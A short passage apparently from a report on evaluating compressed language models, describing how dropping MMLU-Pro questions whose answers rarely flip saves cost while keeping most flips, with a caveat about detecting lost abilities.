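Dropping questions whose answers rarely flip also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times, with some randomness, on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. It got 5,604 of them always right or always wrong. The remaining questions still included 86 to 89% of the flips in two compressed models. Dropping questions this way works for checking general decline, but it is risky when looking for a lost ability, because the dropped questions include those the original model always got right.
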